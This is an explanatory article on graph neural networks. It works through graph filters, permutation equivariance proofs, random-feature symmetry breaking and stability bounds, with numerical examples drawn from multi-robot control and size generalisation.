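# Permutation equivariance and stability in graph neural networks, and whether they let a trained network work on larger graphs

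## Graph filters and the neural networks built from them

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data on a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) and a set of edges that join some pairs of them. Each node carries one or more numbers. The model computes each node's output from its own numbers and those of nearby nodes, using the same trained weights at every node. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, lists travel-time estimates in Google Maps and product recommendations at Amazon among the uses of these models. In other applications the nodes are machines that act, called agents. In a team of robots, for example, an edge joins two robots that can communicate by radio.

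A network that works at more than one size is useful for controlling robot teams. In *Synthesizing Decentralized Controllers with Graph Neural Networks and Imitation Learning*, Gama, Li and colleagues (2020) train a network to copy an expert controller that uses information from every agent at once. Such an expert often requires too much computation for a large team, so they train the network on a small team and then run it on a bigger one. Running a trained network, with its weights unchanged, on a graph it was not trained on is called transfer, and good performance after transfer to larger graphs is called size generalisation.

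People who defend using a trained graph neural network on larger graphs often appeal to two proved properties. Permutation equivariance means that relabelling the nodes relabels the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Stability to graph changes means that the output changes by at most a constant times the size of the change to the graph. Both are hard to understand without knowing the basic operation in these networks, the graph filter, which is fairly simple matrix algebra.

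### The shift operator and the graph filter

The data on a graph with nodes numbered 1 to N is a list x, where xᵢ is the number at node i. The edges are represented by an N × N matrix S, usually called the graph shift operator, whose off-diagonal entries can be nonzero only where an edge joins the two nodes. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro, 2019) uses this definition. The simplest choice of S is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each edge and a 0 everywhere else. Another is the Laplacian, which has −1 for each edge and each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal.

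Entry i of the product Sx is the sum of Sᵢⱼxⱼ over all nodes j, but every term is zero unless j is a neighbour of i or i itself. Node i can therefore compute its entry from its own data and its neighbours', without a copy of the whole graph. To get S²x, each node sends its neighbours the number it has just computed, and every node does the same sum again. After k rounds, each node holds its entry of Sᵏx, which combines data from nodes up to k steps away.

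A graph filter is a weighted sum of these results:

z = Σ hₖSᵏx, with k running from 0 to K.

Training sets the weights h₀, h₁, …, h_K. The construction comes from signal processing. If the nodes are moments in time, with an edge from each moment to the next, then Sx is x delayed by one step, and the graph filter is the ordinary convolution that engineers apply to sound.

As an example, a graph has three nodes in a row, with edges between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. Its adjacency matrix has rows (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The data are x = (1, 2, 4), and the weights are h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0.5.

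- Node 1 has one neighbour, which holds 2, so its entry of Sx is 2.
- Node 2 has neighbours that hold 1 and 4, so its entry is 5.
- Node 3 has one neighbour, which holds 2, so its entry is 2.

That gives Sx = (2, 5, 2), and the output is z = x + 0.5·Sx = (2, 4.5, 5). A third weight would add a multiple of S²x = (5, 4, 5) to the output. Node 1's entry in S²x is 5, the sum of node 3's value, 4, and its own value, 1, which has travelled to node 2 and back.

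### The frequency response

Most of the theory depends on a second way of looking at the same calculation. Suppose the edges run both ways, so that S is symmetric. Then S has N eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N of length one, at right angles to each other. Multiplying an eigenvector by S only rescales it by its eigenvalue λᵢ, so Svᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. Any data x can be written as a weighted sum of the eigenvectors, x = Σ x̃ᵢvᵢ, where x̃ᵢ is the amount of vᵢ in x.

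Apply the filter to one of these pieces. Since S multiplies vᵢ by λᵢ, the power Sᵏ multiplies it by λᵢᵏ, and the whole filter multiplies it by h₀ + h₁λᵢ + h₂λᵢ² + … . So define the function

h(λ) = Σ hₖλᵏ.

This is the frequency response. The filter turns x̃ᵢ into h(λᵢ)x̃ᵢ, and it does so separately for every eigenvector.

For the three nodes in a row, the eigenvalues are √2, 0 and −√2. The weights (1, 0.5) give h(λ) = 1 + 0.5λ. The data (1, 2, 4) is a sum of the three unit eigenvectors with coefficients of about 3.91, −2.12 and 1.09, and the filter multiplies these coefficients by about 1.71, 1 and 0.29. Adding the scaled eigenvectors gives (2, 4.5, 5) again.

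The formula for h(λ) contains the weights but nothing about the graph, so training fixes the whole curve. The graph determines only the eigenvalues at which the filter evaluates that curve and the eigenvectors that split up the data. Adding a fourth node to the end of the row changes the eigenvalues to about ±1.62 and ±0.62, so the filter evaluates the same line, 1 + 0.5λ, at four new points. Gama and colleagues draw this as one fixed curve with two sets of points on it.

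The adjacency matrix of a row of nodes has all its eigenvalues between −2 and 2, however long the row is. A star in which one hub joins 100 other nodes has an eigenvalue of 10, where the curve equals 6. Training only on rows of nodes doesn't test the curve at that eigenvalue, so a filter that works on rows may fail on the star.

### From filters to neural networks

A graph filter is linear: double the data and the output doubles. Stacking filters doesn't help, because one polynomial in S applied after another is still a polynomial in S. A graph convolutional network (GCNN) gets past this by putting a nonlinear function after each filter. With a single number per node, layer l computes

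xₗ = σ(Σ hₗₖSᵏxₗ₋₁),

where xₗ₋₁ is the output of the layer before and σ is a function of one variable that acts on each node separately. A common σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. On the three nodes above, the weights (1, −1) give x − Sx = (−1, −3, 2), and ReLU turns that into (0, 0, 2).

Practical networks keep several numbers, called features, at each node. A layer with F input features and G output features has a separate filter for each input-output pair, or FG filters in all. For each output feature, the layer adds up the results of its F filters and then applies σ. The computation stays local because σ uses no values from other nodes.

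Several well-known designs are versions of this layer. *Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks* (Gama, Isufi and colleagues, 2020) shows that ChebNet, which builds its filters from Chebyshev polynomials, can represent exactly the same functions as a GCNN with the same S. The GCN layer of Kipf and Welling is narrower because it keeps only the weight for k = 1. Theorems that hold for every GCNN therefore apply to these designs too, though the designs can train differently.

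A GCNN has no memory. That matters for a robot whose best action depends on what happened a moment ago. A graph recurrent network (GRNN) adds a hidden state, a list zₜ that holds one or more numbers per node and changes over time. Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Gated Graph Recurrent Neural Networks*, define the update as

zₜ = σ(A(S)xₜ + B(S)zₜ₋₁).

Here A(S) and B(S) are graph filters with their own weights. A(S) acts on the new data and B(S) on the old state, and a third filter turns the state into an output. If A has the weights (1, 0.5) from before, B has the weights (0, 0.5), and the state starts at zero, then the data (1, 2, 4) gives the state (2, 4.5, 5). If the data then drops to zero, the next state is 0.5S times the old state, or (2.25, 3.5, 2.25). A GCNN of the form above, with ReLU, would output zero at that point.

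*Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out message-passing networks as a common framework. These networks replace the fixed multiplication by S with a trained function that computes a message from the data at both ends of an edge. Each node combines its incoming messages by a sum, mean or maximum, and a second trained function updates the node's data. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) treats convolutional layers as the special case in which the message is the sender's transformed data times a constant. It places attention networks, where the multiplier depends on the data at both nodes, between convolutional layers and general message passing.

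### Why a trained network runs on any graph

A filter has K + 1 weights, and a GCNN layer with F input and G output features has (K + 1)FG. Neither count depends on the number of nodes N. The GRNN's weight count doesn't depend on N or on the length of the time sequence.

An ordinary linear map from N numbers to N numbers needs N² weights, one for each pair of nodes. Ruiz, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks*, compared this kind of map with alternatives on a set of film ratings. The nodes were 1,682 films, edges joined films that viewers had rated similarly, and the task was to predict a viewer's missing rating on a scale from 1 to 5.

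| Model | Weights | Average error on unseen ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full linear map | 2.8 million | 1.967 |
| Fully connected neural network | 160,000 | 1.116 |
| Bank of 64 graph filters | 384 | 1.054 |
| Two-layer GCNN | about 10,000 | 0.964 |

The error is the root mean square error over ten random splits of the data. The full linear map can fit the training ratings at least as well as any single graph filter, since a graph filter is a special linear map, but it does much worse on new ratings. Sharing weights forces a model to treat two films alike if their surroundings look the same, so what it learns about one film carries over to others.

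The full linear map also doesn't carry over to another graph. If one film is added, the matrix needs another row and column, and there are no trained weights for them. A GCNN can run on the new graph with the new S and the old weights. The exception is a GCNN whose last layer mixes all the nodes' outputs using a separate weight for each node, which Ruiz and colleagues note can happen when the target isn't one value per node. The number of weights then depends on N, so the network doesn't fit a graph of another size.

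### Running is not the same as working

A network can produce output on a new graph even if that output is poor. The theoretical guarantees on its quality depend on how the new graph differs from the training graph, and there are three cases.

The new graph may be the old one with the nodes numbered differently. If we number the row of three from the other end, the data becomes (4, 2, 1) and the output becomes (5, 4.5, 2), so each node keeps the same input and output values. Equivariance guarantees this for any renumbering, and the proof takes a few lines.

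The edges may also change while the nodes stay the same. If the weight of the edge between nodes 2 and 3 drops from 1 to 0.9, the output changes from (2, 4.5, 5) to (2, 4.3, 4.9). Stability theorems limit how large such changes can be.

The new graph may instead have more nodes or a different topology. Adding a fourth node that holds 3 to the end of the row changes the output to (2, 4.5, 6.5, 5). The outputs at nodes 1 and 2 stay the same, the third output changes because node 3 has a new neighbour, and node 4 has no earlier output to compare with. Whether 6.5 and 5 are good answers depends on the task.

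Equivariance and stability do not by themselves settle this last case, partly because both compare graphs of the same size. Equivariance compares a graph with a reordering of itself, and the stability bounds of Gama and colleagues start from the difference between two shift operators, which exists only if both have the same number of rows. Graphs of different sizes need another basis for comparison, such as the graphon, a limit object for growing dense graphs.

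A network can be equivariant and stable and still be wrong. Suppose the task is to output each node's number of neighbours, the data is 1 at every node, and all the training graphs are rings, so the right answer is always 2. A filter with weights (h₀, h₁) outputs h₀ + 2h₁ on a ring. The weights (0, 1) are correct on every graph, but the weights (1, 0.5) also output 2 on every ring. This second filter is equivariant, and a change to S moves its output by at most half the size of that change times the length of x. At the hub of a star with 100 neighbours, it outputs 51 instead of 100.

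Training from a random start has zero probability of finding (0, 1) here. With a squared error, each training step moves the two weights in the proportion 1 to 2, so training stops at whichever perfect fit lies in that direction from the start. *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for counting the edges of a graph. A one-layer network can solve that task at every size, but training on graphs that are too similar ends, with probability 1, at weights that fail to generalise.

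Symmetry doesn't guarantee that a network's outputs converge as the input grows. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, tested this on sets, which are in effect graphs without edges. They fed larger and larger random samples from one normal distribution to untrained networks that ignored the order of their inputs. The outputs of a network that summed its terms diverged as the sample grew, while those of an otherwise identical network that divided the sum by the sample size n converged to a fixed value.

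Trained networks also give mixed results, here depending on the type of graph. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) tests related networks that predict how the data at each node changes over time. They were trained on 64 nodes and tested on graphs of up to 8,192. Average error stayed flat or rose slowly when nodes had fairly similar numbers of neighbours, but rose noticeably when a few hubs had far more neighbours than the rest.

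## Proof that relabelling the nodes does not matter

The numbers on a graph's nodes are arbitrary. Robots in a team, for example, are numbered only so that their data can be written as a list, so renumbering them should not change what a controller makes each robot do. Renumbering the nodes only reorders the outputs of graph filters, GCNNs and GRNNs in the same way. The proof is short enough to give in full, and its steps also show why it proves nothing about larger graphs.

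### The proof for a graph filter

A permutation matrix P has a single 1 in every row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the data x by the transpose Pᵀ reorders the entries of x. The rows and columns of the graph's matrix S must be reordered in the same way, which turns S into PᵀSP.

The proof needs only one fact, PPᵀ = I, which holds because undoing a reordering gives back the original list. So

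(PᵀSP)(PᵀSP) = PᵀS(PPᵀ)SP = PᵀS²P.

Every further factor cancels in the same way, which gives (PᵀSP)ᵏ = PᵀSᵏP. Now apply this to the renumbered data:

PᵀSᵏP Pᵀx = PᵀSᵏx.

After relabelling, each term of the filter is the old term in the new order. Multiplying the terms by the weights hₖ and adding them gives Pᵀz, the old output in the new order.

In the earlier row of three nodes, with data (1, 2, 4) and weights (1, 0.5), we now swap the labels of the first two nodes. The data becomes (2, 1, 4). The middle node is now node 1, so the adjacency matrix has rows (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). Summing over neighbours gives (5, 2, 2), and the output is (2, 1, 4) + 0.5·(5, 2, 2) = (4.5, 2, 5). This is the old output (2, 4.5, 5) with its first two entries swapped. If we swap the data but keep the old adjacency matrix, the output is (2.5, 4, 4.5), which is not a reordering of the old output.

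Gama and colleagues point out in their paper on stability that the filter is equivariant without access to P. Anyone who knew P could make any linear map equivariant by reordering its matrix to match. The filter doesn't need P because each node just adds up what its neighbours send.

### Layers and memory

A GCNN layer applies a filter and then a function σ at every node. Because σ is the same at every node, reordering the nodes before applying it gives the same result as reordering them afterwards. Reordering a layer's input therefore reorders its output in the same way, and that output is the next layer's input. Repeating this argument for every layer proves the property for the whole network. The proof also holds with several features per node, because P reorders the rows of the data matrix and the weights only mix its columns.

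For a GRNN the argument runs over time instead. The hidden state starts at zero, and a list of zeros looks the same in any order. Suppose the state at time t − 1 is Pᵀzₜ₋₁. Both filters in the update pass the reordering through, and so does σ:

σ(A(PᵀSP)Pᵀxₜ + B(PᵀSP)Pᵀzₜ₋₁) = σ(Pᵀ(A(S)xₜ + B(S)zₜ₋₁)) = Pᵀzₜ.

In the earlier example, the state (2, 4.5, 5) became (2.25, 3.5, 2.25) once the data dropped to zero. With the first two nodes swapped, the state (4.5, 2, 5) becomes (3.5, 2.25, 2.25), which is the earlier result with its first two entries swapped, as equivariance requires.

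Robots move, so their graph changes over time. In their imitation-learning paper, Gama and colleagues therefore replace Sᵏ with the product of the last k matrices, S(t)S(t−1)…, applied to data from k steps ago. The factors PPᵀ cancel there too, as long as the robots keep the same numbering throughout.

Some additions break equivariance. Ruiz and colleagues propose several gates for the GRNN, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale down the new input or the old state. Their time gate is a single number for the whole graph, computed from a weighted sum of the hidden state with a separate weight for every node. After a renumbering, those weights multiply the wrong nodes' values. The time gate also needs more weights on a larger graph. Their node gate uses a graph filter to compute one number per node, so it stays equivariant.

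### What symmetry saves in training data

A graph's symmetries are the renumberings P that leave it unchanged, so that PᵀSP = S. For such a P, the reordered data Pᵀx is a different input on the same graph, and by equivariance the network's output on Pᵀx is its output on x, reordered in the same way.

The only symmetry of the row of three, besides leaving it unchanged, is flipping it end to end. A filter that outputs (2, 4.5, 5) for the data (1, 2, 4) must output (5, 4.5, 2) for (4, 2, 1), even if (4, 2, 1) was not in the training data. Gama and colleagues illustrate this in the stability paper with a graph made of an inner and an outer hexagon. Two sets of data on it look quite different, but exchanging the hexagons and rotating by 180 degrees turns one into the other. A network that learns to classify one has therefore learned to classify the other. Ruiz and colleagues describe this as an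 implicit form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples. Mirrored copies would be redundant for an equivariant network, because the error on a mirrored example equals the error on the original whatever the weights, provided the right answer is mirrored too.

Taken literally, this saves little for most real graphs. A row of 100 nodes has the same single flip as a row of three, and an irregular graph may have no symmetries at all. Gama and colleagues argue that graphs without perfect symmetries can still contain parts that nearly match. The larger saving probably comes from sharing weights between nodes, as in the film example, and it doesn't need a symmetry of the whole graph. A filter with two weights computes h₀xᵢ + h₁(xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₊₁) at each of the 98 inner nodes of the 100-node row, so one set of data gives it 98 examples of the same small calculation.

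### Imitating an expert under any numbering

A network that learns by copying an expert controller gets its weights from a team with one particular numbering. In the imitation-learning paper, Gama and colleagues prove that a different numbering would not have led to better weights, provided the team's cost function does not depend on the numbering.

The matrix X has one row of data per agent, the matrix U has one row of actions per agent, and c(X, U) is the cost. The cost is permutation invariant if c(PᵀX, PᵀU) = c(X, U) for every permutation matrix P, which renumbers the agents. In flocking, where the agents try to reach a common velocity, the cost is the average squared gap between each agent's velocity and the team's mean. This cost is permutation invariant because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Training minimizes the expected size of Φ(X; S) − Π(X) over the network's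 weights, where Φ gives the network's actions and Π the expert's.

Now renumber the team and look at the same error:

- The network is equivariant, so its actions become PᵀΦ(X; S).
- The expert minimises a cost that ignores the numbering, so its actions become PᵀΠ(X).
- The difference is Pᵀ(Φ(X; S) − Π(X)), which has the same size as before, because reordering a list doesn't change its sum of squares.

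The two errors are equal for every choice of weights, so the weights that minimise one also minimise the other.

The claim about the expert requires all agents to share the same dynamics, in addition to an invariant cost. If robot 1 is heavy and robot 2 is light, and X doesn't include their masses, the best actions depend on which robot has which number. Adding each robot's mass to its own row of data would repair the example. *Symmetries-enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly requires both shared dynamics and a shared reward. According to *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2021), older papers call policies with this permutation symmetry "functionally homogeneous" or use the term "agent anonymity".

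The expert also must not break ties by node number. Suppose two identical robots face each other across a doorway that fits one, and either order is equally good. "The lower number goes first" is then an optimal rule, but renumbering the robots can change which one goes first, so the expert is not permutation equivariant. An equivariant network can't copy this rule because it must give both robots the same output. If the expert outputs 1 for "go" and 0 for "wait", the closest the network can get to (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5).

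Even where the proof applies, it is about the best possible weights, and the error is averaged over states that the expert visits. Gama and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-based training may not find those weights.

### Targets that belong to particular agents

Gama and colleagues give a case that fails the condition, in which agent 1 must reach target 1 and agent 2 must reach target 2. For example, suppose the agents are at 0 and 10 on a line and their targets are at 1 and 9. The total distance is 1 + 1 = 2. If we swap the agents' labels, agent 1 is at 10 with its target at 1, and agent 2 is at 0 with its target at 9, so the total is 9 + 9 = 18. Gama and colleagues conclude that graph neural networks don't suit this problem.

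If each agent may instead go to the nearest target, the total is 2 under both numberings and the condition holds. But this changes the task, because with the agents at 0 and 2, both would go to the target at 1 and neither would go to the one at 9. A cost equal to the smallest total over all one-to-one pairings of agents with targets avoids this and is also permutation invariant.

But robots in a warehouse usually do have their own destinations, and the same paper trains networks for that kind of path planning. Each robot receives a map centred on itself and the direction to its own goal, so the goal is part of the robot's row and moves with it when we renumber the robots. In the example on the line, the rows would be (position 0, goal 1) and (position 10, goal 9), and the total distance is 2 whichever order we list them in. So "labelled" tasks are out of reach only when the labels are the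 only record of which robot should go where.

### One size at a time

The permutation matrix P has as many rows as there are nodes, so it can reorder a graph of 50 nodes but can't turn it into a graph of 100.

The literature sometimes claims more than this. Gama, Tolstaya and Ribeiro (2020), in *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Controllers*, write that equivariance and stability together "confirm that GCNNs scale to larger graphs". In the longer imitation-learning paper, flocking controllers trained on 50 agents also work on 100. The paper attributes this to the same two properties, though its introduction cites a separate theory of transfer for it.

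Equivariance alone can't explain why some networks work on larger teams and others don't. The proof holds for every choice of weights, including those of the neighbour-counting filter that was right on every ring and wrong on the star.

### Agents that the network cannot tell apart

Equivariance also limits what a network can compute on a graph of fixed size. Suppose a symmetry of the graph also leaves the data unchanged, so that PᵀSP = S and Pᵀx = x. Then the output z must satisfy z = Pᵀz, so any two nodes the symmetry exchanges get the same output. No choice of weights avoids this, and neither does memory, since two nodes with identical histories have identical hidden states.

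Identical actions are sometimes fine, as when two robots meet head-on in a wide corridor and each steps to its own right. At the doorway that fits only one robot, however, identical actions mean that both go or both wait.

Nakao, Kasaura and Kozuno (2025), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation*, study this kind of deadlock in robots that share one policy and see each other's positions and velocities but not each other's goals. Their hardest test starts the robots around a circle and sends each to the opposite side. In one simulated run under ORCA, an established collision-avoidance rule, the robots yielded to each other and stopped. Their remedy is a learned planner that tells each robot, at randomly staggered times, on which side to pass each of the others. With seven small tabletop robots, it succeeded significantly more often than two other controllers on the circle test, but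 success rates on random goals didn't differ significantly, as you'd expect if symmetry was the trouble. The planner isn't a graph neural network, and they trained a separate one for each number of robots, so it doesn't transfer to larger teams as it stands.

Sometimes the nodes' states can distinguish nodes that the graph's structure does not. *Multi-Attractor GNNs* (2026) takes a two-node graph that is unchanged by a swap and supposes that the nodes' states always lie in two separate regions, one node in each. The network can then tell the nodes apart by region. It isn't enough for the states to be far apart, because if they sit at opposite points of a circle but can be anywhere on it, there are no fixed regions to identify the nodes.

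### Random numbers as tie-breakers

The general way to break such a tie is to give each node an extra random number. If the two robots at the doorway draw 0.3 and 0.8 and exchange them, the layer with weights (1, −1) and ReLU outputs (0, 0.5), so the second robot goes and the first waits. If a third robot joins and draws 0.6, each robot subtracts the sum of the other two numbers from its own. All three results are negative, so no robot moves. Subtracting the largest of the neighbours' numbers instead of their sum leaves exactly one positive result for any number of robots.

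*On Representing Mixed-Integer Linear Programs by Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proves that random features let these networks represent whether an optimisation problem with whole-number variables has a solution, including cases where they would otherwise fail because some nodes look identical. However, drawing several fresh sets of random numbers for each problem can make training difficult. The experiments there use one fixed set for all problems, in order to test the theorems directly. A fixed set acts as node identifiers, so the network can learn what "the node with 0.37" usually does. Its output can then depend on how the nodes are numbered, and an extra node in a larger graph has no assigned number. Fresh draws preserve equivariance on average, though not in any single run.

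*Using Random Noise Equivariantly to Boost Graph Neural Networks Universally* (2025) reduces the training needed by building symmetry into the noise. If each node gets C random numbers and the network ignores their order, it has to learn from C! times fewer distinct inputs, or 24 times fewer when C is 4.

Earlier work proved that random features let message-passing networks approximate any function of a graph that doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, as long as the number of nodes is fixed. Nerem, Black and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* that, for some functions, no single network with one set of weights is accurate at every graph size.

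Their result covers networks in which changing every node's starting number by at most δ changes the output by at most Lδ, with the same L for every graph size. Networks that combine messages by mean or maximum and average over the nodes at the end satisfy this. Rounding the random starting numbers to a fixed, finite set of values, which they call colours, then changes the average output very little, however large the graph. So the network can do little more than it could with those colours alone, and in a large graph many nodes must share a colour. The doorway example gives some intuition, since draws of 0.300 and 0.301 produce an output of only 0.001, and turning that into a firm "go" takes a steep function. As the number of nodes grows, the draws lie closer together, but the steepness of a trained network stays fixed.

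The proof builds pairs of graphs out of many small blocks. In each pair of blocks, one is a ring of six nodes and the other is two separate triangles. Every node has two neighbours, so a message-passing network without random features can't tell the blocks apart. Random colours don't help if each block ends up with a single colour. With two colours, this happens to one block with probability 1/32 and to both with probability 1/1,024. If it happens to both blocks in any pair, the network can't tell the two large graphs apart. With 10,000 pairs of blocks, only about one draw of colours in 17,500 avoids this. The number of draws needed therefore grows exponentially with the size of the graph, and adding colours helps far more than adding draws.

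That is a worst case, and Nerem and colleagues also find useful tasks for which the number of draws needed doesn't grow with the graph. One is detecting whether a given small tree is present at a node. For a tree of four nodes, 50 draws with four colours keep the chance of missing it below 1% on a graph of any size.

They also trained networks on random graphs of 16 or 32 nodes to find certain bridges, which are edges whose removal cuts a graph in two, and tested them on graphs of 512 nodes. Without random colours, the networks scored exactly 50%, the same as guessing. With 16 random draws of colours per graph, accuracy on the large graphs rose with the number of available colours, but it was lower for bridges that cut off a larger piece.

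## Bounds on the effect of small changes to the graph

Equivariance covers two graphs that differ only in node numbering. In practice the edges change too. A radio link weakens as two robots move apart, and a film graph built from fewer ratings has slightly different edge weights. The stability theorems of Gama and colleagues limit the effect of such changes to a constant times ε, the size of the change. The strength of this guarantee depends on how we measure ε and how large the constant is.

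### Measuring a change

The size of a matrix E, written ‖E‖, is the largest factor by which multiplying by E can lengthen a list of data. For a symmetric matrix it is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs. The simplest distance between two graphs S and Ŝ, ‖Ŝ − S‖, depends on how the nodes are numbered. If we swap the labels of the first two nodes in the row of three, the graph is the same, but the new matrix differs from the old one by 1.41, which equals ‖S‖. Gama and colleagues therefore use the smallest distance over all renumberings of Ŝ, so that a graph and its renumbered copy are at distance zero. They compare outputs in the same way, with the data renumbered to match.

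Measuring distance up to relabelling works when the numbering is arbitrary. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, point out that a node in a social network is a particular user, so its number should stay fixed when the graph changes. The same is often true of robots, because each carries its own data. Suppose three robots stand in a row with data (1, 2, 4), and robot 1 moves to the middle. The team still forms a row of three, so the distance up to relabelling is zero, but the output of the filter with weights (1, 0.5) changes from (2, 4.5, 5) to (4, 2.5, 4.5). The theorems also hold for a fixed numbering if we measure ε with that numbering, which gives ε = 1.41 here.

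Once the numbering is settled, the simplest way to describe a change is Ŝ = S + E, which Gama and colleagues call an absolute perturbation. If the edge between nodes 2 and 3 weakens from 1 to 0.9, E has −0.1 in two places and its size, ε, is 0.1. But a change of 0.1 is small for an edge of weight 1 and huge for an edge of weight 0.01. Measuring ε as a fraction of ‖S‖ doesn't help much, because the strongest part of the graph determines ‖S‖. If a hub is joined to 100 neighbours by edges of weight 1, ‖S‖ is at least 10, so a change of 1% is enough to delete an edge of weight 0.1 elsewhere in the graph.

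Gama and colleagues prefer a relative perturbation, Ŝ = S + ES + SE. When E is diagonal with entries eᵢ, the edge between i and j goes from Sᵢⱼ to (1 + eᵢ + eⱼ)Sᵢⱼ, so the same entries change weak edges by less than strong ones. Weakening the edge from 1 to 0.9 corresponds to the diagonal entries 0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, so the relative change has size 0.05.

Some changes don't fit this description. If two robots have no neighbours, their rows and columns of S are all zeros, so ES + SE has a zero for that pair for every E. No E can therefore describe two isolated robots coming into radio range of each other. Deleting an edge can fit, but the E it requires isn't small. Removing the edge between nodes 2 and 3 takes an E of size 0.5.

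### Scaling every edge by 5%

Changing a graph shifts its eigenvalues, so a stable filter needs a frequency response h(λ) that doesn't vary too quickly. Gama and colleagues use two versions of this condition, both for filters that never amplify their input (|h(λ)| ≤ 1).

A filter is Lipschitz with constant C if |h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C|λ₂ − λ₁|, which means that the slope of h is never steeper than C. A filter is integral Lipschitz if

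|h(λ₂) − h(λ₁)| ≤ C · |λ₂ − λ₁| / (|λ₁ + λ₂|/2).

This implies |λh′(λ)| ≤ C, so the slope at λ is at most C/|λ|. The response can be very steep near zero but must be nearly flat at large eigenvalues.

To see why the second condition suits relative changes, multiply every edge weight by 1 + ε, with ε = 0.05. The eigenvectors stay the same and every eigenvalue grows by 5%. An eigenvalue of 1 moves by 0.05, but an eigenvalue of 20 moves by 1. Here is how far the response can change at each eigenvalue when C = 1:

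| Eigenvalue | After scaling | Largest change, Lipschitz | Largest change, integral Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 21 | 1 | 0.049 |

The last column is constant because λ cancels. The eigenvalue moves by ελ and the midpoint is (2 + ε)λ/2, so their ratio is 2ε/(2 + ε), or about 0.049. Gama and colleagues print 2 − ε in the denominator, a harmless misprint that gives 0.051.

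A change of 1 in the response is large for a filter whose response never exceeds 1. For example, a response that rises from 0 at λ = 19 to 1 at λ = 20 and falls back to 0 at λ = 21 is Lipschitz with C = 1. This filter keeps the component at eigenvalue 20 on the original graph but removes it entirely on the scaled graph.

Training doesn't guarantee a small C. The response 1 + 0.5λ has λh′(λ) = 0.5λ, which is at most 1 on any row of nodes but reaches 5 on the star with 100 neighbours. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019), by the same three authors, adds a training penalty proportional to the largest |λh′(λ)| on a chosen interval, such as the range of the training graph's eigenvalues. Too heavy a penalty drives every weight except h₀ to zero, leaving a filter that is perfectly stable but ignores the graph. The penalty has no direct effect outside the interval.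 A polynomial that is nearly flat between −2 and 2 can be steep at 10, so a filter that is stable on the training graph may be unstable on a graph with larger eigenvalues.

### What stability costs

A filter that separates eigenvalues 19 and 20, with h(19) = 0 and h(20) = 1, needs an integral Lipschitz constant of at least 19.5. With that constant, the 5% scaling can change the response by 0.95.

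The C needed to separate two eigenvalues depends only on their ratio. It is 1.5 for 0.01 and 0.02, for 1 and 2, and for 10 and 20. A filter with C = 1.5 can therefore separate very close eigenvalues near zero, but its responses at 19 and 20 differ by at most 0.077. A tighter proof would not remove this limit, because the filter with a peak at 20 does fail when the edge weights grow by 5%. A linear filter therefore can't be stable and also separate neighbouring large eigenvalues.

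Gama and colleagues argue that the nonlinear function σ gets around this, and that this helps explain why GCNNs outperform linear filters. Consider the row of three with the Laplacian as S, whose eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. The data (1, −2, 1) is an eigenvector at the largest eigenvalue, 3. ReLU turns it into (1, 0, 1), which is

⅔·(1, 1, 1) + ⅓·(1, −2, 1).

The list (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. So ReLU has moved part of the data from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, where a filter in the next layer can be both sharp and stable. A linear filter can't do this because it only rescales the part of the data along each eigenvector.

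This doesn't work for every pair of inputs. ReLU turns (1, −2, 1) into (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) into (0, 2, 0). Both outputs have the same component at eigenvalue 0, ⅔·(1, 1, 1), so they still differ only at eigenvalue 3.

Pfrommer, Gama and Ribeiro (2020), in *Discriminability of Single-Layer Graph Neural Networks*, work out when this happens. They fix a cutoff eigenvalue above which a stable filter is nearly flat, and take two inputs that differ only above it. A single layer with a strictly increasing σ fails to separate the inputs exactly when, for each filter that passes anything above the cutoff, the slope of σ between the two filtered inputs is the same at every node. ReLU isn't strictly increasing, but in the example its slope is ½ both between 1 and −1 and between −2 and 2, so the layer fails there too. If no filter passes anything above the cutoff, σ doesn't help separate the inputs.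 Using more filters helps, since each one is another chance for the slopes to differ. Adding σ also doesn't reduce the layer's ability to separate inputs, provided at least one filter is zero above the cutoff.

So the claim that GCNNs are both stable and able to separate such inputs holds for many pairs of inputs, but not all. It also doesn't imply that training will find weights that achieve this.

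### The bounds for filters and GCNNs

For a relative change of size ε and an integral Lipschitz filter, Gama and colleagues prove that on data of length 1 the output changes by at most

2C(1 + δ√N)ε,

plus terms that shrink like ε². Here C is the filter's integral Lipschitz constant and N is the number of nodes. The number δ measures how badly the eigenvectors of E line up with those of S. If U and V are the matrices of eigenvectors of E and S, then δ = (‖U − V‖ + 1)² − 1. For absolute changes and Lipschitz filters, the bound is C(1 + δ√N)ε, with C now the ordinary Lipschitz constant.

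The proof splits the change into two parts. In the first, E has the same eigenvectors as S, with eigenvalues mᵢ no larger than ε. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of S then moves to λᵢ + 2mᵢλᵢ, and the response there changes by about 2mᵢλᵢh′(λᵢ), which is at most 2Cε because |λh′(λ)| ≤ C. This accounts for the 1 in the brackets. The argument is the same as in the scaling example, except that each eigenvector has its own growth rate.

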